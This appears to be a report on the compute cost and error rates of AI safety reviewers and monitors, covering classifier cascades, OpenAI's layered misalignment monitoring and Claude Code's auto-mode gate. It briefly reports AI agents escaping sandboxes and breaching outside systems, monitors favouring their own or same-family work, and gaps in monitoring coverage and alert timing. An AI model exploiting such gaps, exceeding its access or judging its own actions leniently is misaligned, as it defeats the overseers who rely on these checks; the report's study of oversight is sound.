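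A developer doesn't have to run an expensive reviewer on everything. In a cascade, a cheap reviewer reads all outputs and sends the suspicious ones to a more capable reviewer. The total cost is:

total cost = cost of the cheap reviewer + share escalated × cost of the expensive reviewer

Suppose the first reviewer uses 1% as much compute as generating the output, the second uses 50%, and the first escalates 4% of outputs to the second. The cascade then adds 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 3% to the compute used for generation. Running the second reviewer on every output would add 50%.

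The same formula gives the average delay. If the first review takes 10 ms and the second takes 2 seconds, the average is 10 + 0.04 × 2,000 = 90 ms. But 96% of users wait only 10 ms, and the rest wait just over 2 seconds.

The second reviewer, which uses more computing, checks only the outputs that the first one escalates, so it can't catch what the first one misses. If the first reviewer catches 80% of unsafe outputs and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 80%. Developers therefore set the first stage to escalate readily, which they can do because escalation doesn't block anything by itself. In the example, doubling the escalated share to 8% raises the total computing used for review only from 3% to 5%.

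### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples it generates from written rules and uses them to check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper.

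*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on later models. The table shows how much computing each design used relative to the older one, and the share of real requests it refused.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
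| A cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cascade of two classifiers can be used to check the formula. Its first stage used about a third as much computing per input as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The first stage's share of the total should then be 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.1), or 77%, which is the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade reduced computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier. Most of the reduction came from newer classifiers and more efficient software, which account for a factor of 3. Adding the first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

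With the probe, the first stage added almost no compute, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage in a month-long test on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. If the probe escalates the same share of that traffic, the second stage must use around 18% as much compute as generating the answer. The 1% figure doesn't apply to models that take less compute to run, because the same classifier would add about 5% on a model that takes a fifth as much.

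Anthropic also says the new refusal rate, 0.05%, is 87% lower than the first version's. That comparison uses the 0.38-point increase, which is based on about 19 refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and reset its thresholds, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the new rate only about a third lower. The reduction in computation is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

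### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, even though small, fast classifiers limit what its Safety Reasoner has to process. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy review, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so 16% is a peak rather than a permanent level.

OpenAI's more recent estimate, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the models under review use to produce outputs, though this varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson confirmed that the estimate reflects OpenAI's internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

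The two percentages have different bases. Adding 20% to a workload makes monitoring about 17% of the new total, close to the 16% that OpenAI reported for safety reasoning. Both are far above Anthropic's 1%, but the gap doesn't show that either company's reviewers are more efficient, because Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a few subjects, whereas OpenAI's monitors review long sessions in which agents use tools.

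### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a cascade with more stages, which the company had expanded after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. NDTV Profit and Diario TI give the details:

1. Probes read the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, despite false alarms, and also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
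2. A model reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs flagged cases. It can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation. One version looks for security incidents and another for behaviour worth researching.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

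The random sample partly makes up for bad actions that the probes miss. Each missed action has a 5% chance of reaching the model reviewer. If an agent takes 50 such actions and the system samples each one independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one reaches the reviewer. In the earlier example, sending on 5% of the unflagged outputs would raise the computing needed for the cascade from 3% to 5.4%.

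In reinforcement learning of frontier models and internal use of Codex, everything skips the probes and goes straight to the model reviewer. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. An agent can work for a long time within one turn, so OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic much more thinly. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the company checks transcripts after the fact and samples part of the traffic at 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of 100 separate bad actions is only 18%. The traffic sampled at this rate included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

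### How quickly an alert leads to a stop

NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes of the system's first alert. The delay after the bad action itself can be longer, because the agent may have acted well before the reviewer's next check.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also strengthened the system because of this incident, so detecting it early is weak evidence that the system would detect new incidents early.

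In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If an agent wrote 80 tokens a second, it could write about 86,000 tokens in those 18 minutes. A response this fast can interrupt an attack that takes hours, but it can't prevent a single harmful command.

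Stopping the model is now the quickest step. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the software running the models checks whether each job still has permission to continue. The delay comes from storing recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the 35-second figure.

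Review also takes up people's attention. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour, according to Diario TI. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of the monitoring in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found, but the two groups didn't assess its later changes.

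### Whether the verdicts affect training

OpenAI has documented that when a training example triggers one of these monitors, the company leaves the example's reward unchanged and keeps it in the training data, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its misconduct. The monitors are therefore held out by the test in the first section. People can still change a run in response to a monitor's verdict. After the September alert, for example, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment.

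Keeping the monitors out of the reward also saves time. If a verdict affected the reward, each update would have to wait for it, and an investigation can take many minutes. With asynchronous monitoring, training continues while the monitors work. But the model may already have learned from a flagged example by the time anybody reads the report.

OpenAI also trains on other safety judgments. In its August account of the monitoring, the company said it was improving its reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It therefore spends time and computing on both safety training and review.

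### Whether training is really paid for once

The argument that developers pay for safety training only once is stronger when review costs more. Suppose extra safety training costs $2 million and running the model over its lifetime costs $500 million. Review that adds 20% would cost $100 million, and review that adds 1% would cost $5 million. Training is cheaper in both cases, but it could save $98 million in the first and only $3 million in the second. Based on Anthropic's figures, the argument is therefore much weaker when the reviewer is a narrow classifier on an expensive model, but based on OpenAI's, it remains strong for monitoring agents.

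A developer is unlikely to save all the time and computing that review takes. If the model behaves better, the developer might be justified in running the reviewer on fewer outputs, but would still have to review some to check that the behaviour hasn't changed.

Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model. A change in policy may require more training, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard needs only the new policy text. A reviewer inside the reward also has to score every answer used in the training, about 100,000 in one of Wong and colleagues' small runs.

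Some safety training adds computing to every request. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains the model to reason about the rules before it answers. If that takes 50 extra tokens before a 500-token answer, generating the response takes about 10% more computing, ten times the increase Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers, and the user has to wait for those tokens. Training that changes the answer without lengthening the reasoning avoids both the extra computing and the delay. For users who need an immediate reply, this is an advantage over any reviewer that has to finish before the reply is shown.

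## How often reviewers are wrong and what the errors cost

A reviewer can miss an unsafe output, which then reaches the user or takes effect, or flag a safe one, which may leave someone without an answer. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe outputs it flags. Almost all of a typical model's outputs are safe, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce far more mistakes than poor recall does.

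### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model produces one million outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and a reviewer has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The reviewer catches 95 unsafe outputs and misses 5. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 safe outputs, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

The share of flags that are right is the reviewer's precision:

precision = recall × u / (recall × u + false-positive rate × (1 − u))

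Here u is the share of outputs that are unsafe. On a test set where half the outputs are unsafe, the same reviewer has a precision of 99.5%, so a developer can't assume that a reviewer's precision on a benchmark will hold in real use. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This reviewer judges 99.5% of the million outputs correctly, but a reviewer that never flagged anything would judge 99.99% correctly.

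Even with low precision, the reviewer's flags are a good way to decide what a more careful reviewer should read, because one flagged output in 54 is unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 before review. They are a much worse reason to block an output or suspend a user's account.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows how the same million outputs would be classified at different alarm thresholds, assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread and that d′ is 4.2, which matches the example.

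| Unsafe outputs caught | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | about 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 20 | about 360 | 18% |
| 50 | 50 | about 12 | 80% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combines the two errors in one formula:

cost = (1 − u) × false-positive rate + u × λ × miss rate

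λ is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. Catching 95 unsafe outputs instead of 80 adds about 310 false alarms for each extra catch, so it is worth doing if λ is above 310. Going from 95 to 99 adds about 6,000 for each extra catch. A forum that removes insults would probably refuse both trades. A developer trying to prevent a biological attack might accept both, especially if a flag only sends the output to a second reviewer.

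In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts. One of the models, a version of Qwen3Guard, labels some prompts "controversial". Treating those prompts as unsafe instead of safe raises its recall from 46.75% to 83.97% but lowers its precision from 89.12% to 68.79%. These figures imply that its false-positive rate rises from about 7% to 46%.

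Blocking 46% of safe requests would be too much for any service, but the safe prompts in this benchmark were unusually hard to judge. They all came from one collection, whose prompts an automatic scorer had rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. The benchmark counted prompts with scores of up to 0.5 as safe, and about four in five of these scored above 0.3. The false-positive rate on ordinary requests should be much lower.

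### What the benchmarks find

Recall among the other guard models in that benchmark ranged from 84% for Qwen3Guard to 16% for a small model trained to detect hate speech, and larger models were not reliably better. On average, the 14 models caught 78% of prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of threats.

The models' results also differ widely between datasets, which the overall ranking doesn't show. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the unsafe prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse, while the next four models in that ranking caught all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of unsafe prompts overall, though it might do much better or worse with a different policy.

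Hu tested general-purpose models and guard models on the same items, about 1,400 in all, taken from seven safety datasets. Roughly half were harmful. The results for some of the general-purpose models show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
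| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

Llama flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo passed a statement without slurs that said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Swapping the order of the two possible answers reversed the direction of some models' errors, so apparent caution or leniency can come partly from the question's format.

The four guard models Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a dataset with a broader range of harms.

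*PolyGuard*, which tested 19 guard models, also found that they handled field-specific harms poorly. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones. A developer therefore needs to test a reviewer on the topics its users ask about. It also needs to test the reviewer in its users' languages, because Hu's test and the 14-model benchmark were both in English and don't measure how much accuracy the reviewers would lose in Swahili or Hindi.

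Applying several policies at once is harder still. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on a multi-policy accuracy test, and the company's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores aren't comparable with accuracy on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that guard models have no common evaluation standard, which makes published figures hard to compare.

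### What a reviewer's confidence is worth

A reviewer is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters when developers use confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look, as with the gate in *Jev-as-a-Reward*.

Hu sorted each model's verdicts into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts in that band that were correct. Averaged over all verdicts, the gap was about 13 percentage points for OLMo and 37 for Llama. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident.

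A simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of the gap. If p is the reviewer's probability that an item is harmful, the corrected probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = log(p / (1 − p))

Developers choose the temperature, T, using labelled examples. OLMo needed a T of 2.7, which turns a probability of 99% into about 85%. Llama needed 9.0, which turns it into about 62%. The correction reduced the average gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change any verdict or how the reviewer ranks items.

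How a model ranks items by confidence determines how much human help can achieve. When people took over the half of the items on which Gemma was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% on the items it kept. After the same handover, OLMo still got 24.7% of its remaining items wrong, even though it was much better calibrated than Gemma.

Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose half the items in a test set are harmful, and a reviewer's 90% score correctly means a 90% chance of harm. If only one output in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, and the reviewer scores harmful and harmless outputs as it did in the test, an output with the same score has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. Developers who calibrate a reviewer on a balanced test set therefore have to adjust its probabilities before using them on real traffic.

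### The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions, much as Auto-review does for Codex. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick verdict and leans toward blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system:

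| | Safe actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 simulated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 780 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it let through. That is a good trade for a tool that people use all day, but not where a single mistake could destroy a company's data. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

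In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for instance, doesn't authorise deleting its history.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo Research tested it with simulated attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Better information can reduce both kinds of error, unlike a new threshold. But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for the improved version, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, though, the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands.

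An independent test gave a much less favourable result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to cancel old computing jobs. They judged the safety of each of the 253 actions that would change something, and found that 81% of the unsafe ones went ahead. Auto mode exempts some routine actions from review, so 37% of the actions never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Because it blocked about 30% of both kinds, its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart on these tasks.

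Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with the 17%, because they designed the tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. Both results can be accurate, since a reviewer that does well in everyday work may still fail when the user's permission is unclear.

Error rates also leave out anything the reviewer never receives. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

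### A code reviewer that stays quiet when unsure

OpenAI deliberately accepted more misses in its automatic code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

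P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment whenever it is at least 21% likely to be right. If a correct comment would instead save 100 hours, the threshold drops to 0.25%. So even if the reviewer should stay silent about a doubtful minor bug, it can be worth raising many false alarms about a possible disaster, as long as people keep reading them.

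When the reviewer could read the whole codebase and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it could read only the proposed change.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer bug fixes after changes were merged, but give no figure. They worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

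They recommend using different reviewers for training and for people. Like Wong and colleagues, they accept more false alarms from a check used in training. That check can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer for people has to work out what the author wanted and avoid wasting their attention. If developers use one reviewer for both jobs, the model may learn overly cautious habits that satisfy the check but annoy users. Even developers who aren't worried about deception therefore have a practical reason to keep at least one reviewer out of the reward.

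The code reviewer and the Codex agent that writes code used the same underlying model, so OpenAI watched for signs that the reviewer was being lenient with the agent's work. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. OpenAI considered these rates similar, but they measure how useful the comments were and don't count bugs the reviewer missed.

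### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistake

If a model has learned a wrong figure for a safe drug dose, a reviewer that learned the same figure will pass the answer. A second reviewer may have learned it too. For two checks that each miss a share m of unsafe outputs, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, so the second check prevents less than half of the first one's misses.

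Several studies suggest that language models' errors are strongly correlated:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.
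- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

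A safety system can block an output if any reviewer objects, instead of requiring a majority vote. This catches problems that only one reviewer notices, but it also causes more false alarms. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of safe outputs would together flag almost 1% if their errors were independent.

None of these studies measured safety reviewers. Exam questions include tempting wrong answers that many models might choose, and a forecasting error isn't the same as a missed danger. But if safety reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.77, two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangers would both miss 7.9% of them.

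### Whether a reviewer from another family helps

Some reviewers are also lenient toward models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that every judge it tested gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged responses from models in all three families. They were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after the analysis controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

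*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that monitors rated the same action more favourably when it appeared to be their own work, especially if the action was harmful or the code was wrong. Developers may be able to reduce this bias simply by presenting the action as somebody else's, without switching to another company's model.

Judges' bias toward models from their own company isn't always large enough to matter. *CoEval* (2026) ranks models using a panel of judges from several companies. Leaving out judges' scores for models from their own company changed no ranking and moved no model's score by more than 0.016. This may be because a mixed panel already dilutes the bias, which wouldn't happen in a system with one reviewer.

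Choosing a reviewer from another model family probably removes only a small part of the shared error. On the exam questions, Kim and colleagues found that a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. On a second set of models, where agreement averaged 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8.

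A small gain in independence isn't worth a large loss of accuracy. Suppose the first check misses 10% of unsafe outputs. A second reviewer from the same family also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, so 6.4% of unsafe outputs get past both. A reviewer from another family, with a correlation of 0.5, would reduce that to 5.5% if it were equally accurate, but if it missed 15%, 6.9% would get past both. Developers should prefer another family when the candidates are about equally accurate, and otherwise compare how many unsafe outputs get past both checks. They would need to repeat the comparison after training, since spillover can change how well a reviewer works.

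### People who stop reading the alarms

People get worse at reviewing as the number of alarms grows, though they may be a more independent check than another model. In the example of a million outputs, a tired employee who released every flagged output without reading it would be right 98% of the time but would let all 95 unsafe ones through.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers reviewed Claude Code's permission requests without knowing what the study was about. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

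The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study to support making auto mode the default, and its comparison covers only misses. But users' behaviour in real sessions is consistent with the study's findings. Users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do review some things carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

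Combining the classifier with the human testers would have helped very little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, testers blocked only 6. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so testers tended to miss the same commands the classifier did.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

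### Appeals

Users are less likely to switch off a strict reviewer if they can recover from its mistakes. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm often leads to just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Users can't override some rules within auto mode. To send private data outside, for example, they have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

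Appeals also reduce the work of finding false alarms. At five minutes each, checking all 5,095 flags in the example would take a person about 425 hours. If a tenth of the people with wrongly flagged outputs appealed, checking their 500 cases would take about 42 hours. People who produced unsafe outputs could appeal too, and if all 95 did, about one appeal in six should be rejected. A reviewer who got used to granting appeals would approve those unsafe outputs as well.

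Appeals can't be used to count the unsafe outputs that got through, because nobody appeals those. Random checks don't help much when harm is this rare. If people read 10,000 of the outputs that the reviewer passed, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five it missed. Developers can instead plant known unsafe outputs and count how many the reviewer catches, though the result is less reliable the less the planted outputs resemble real ones.
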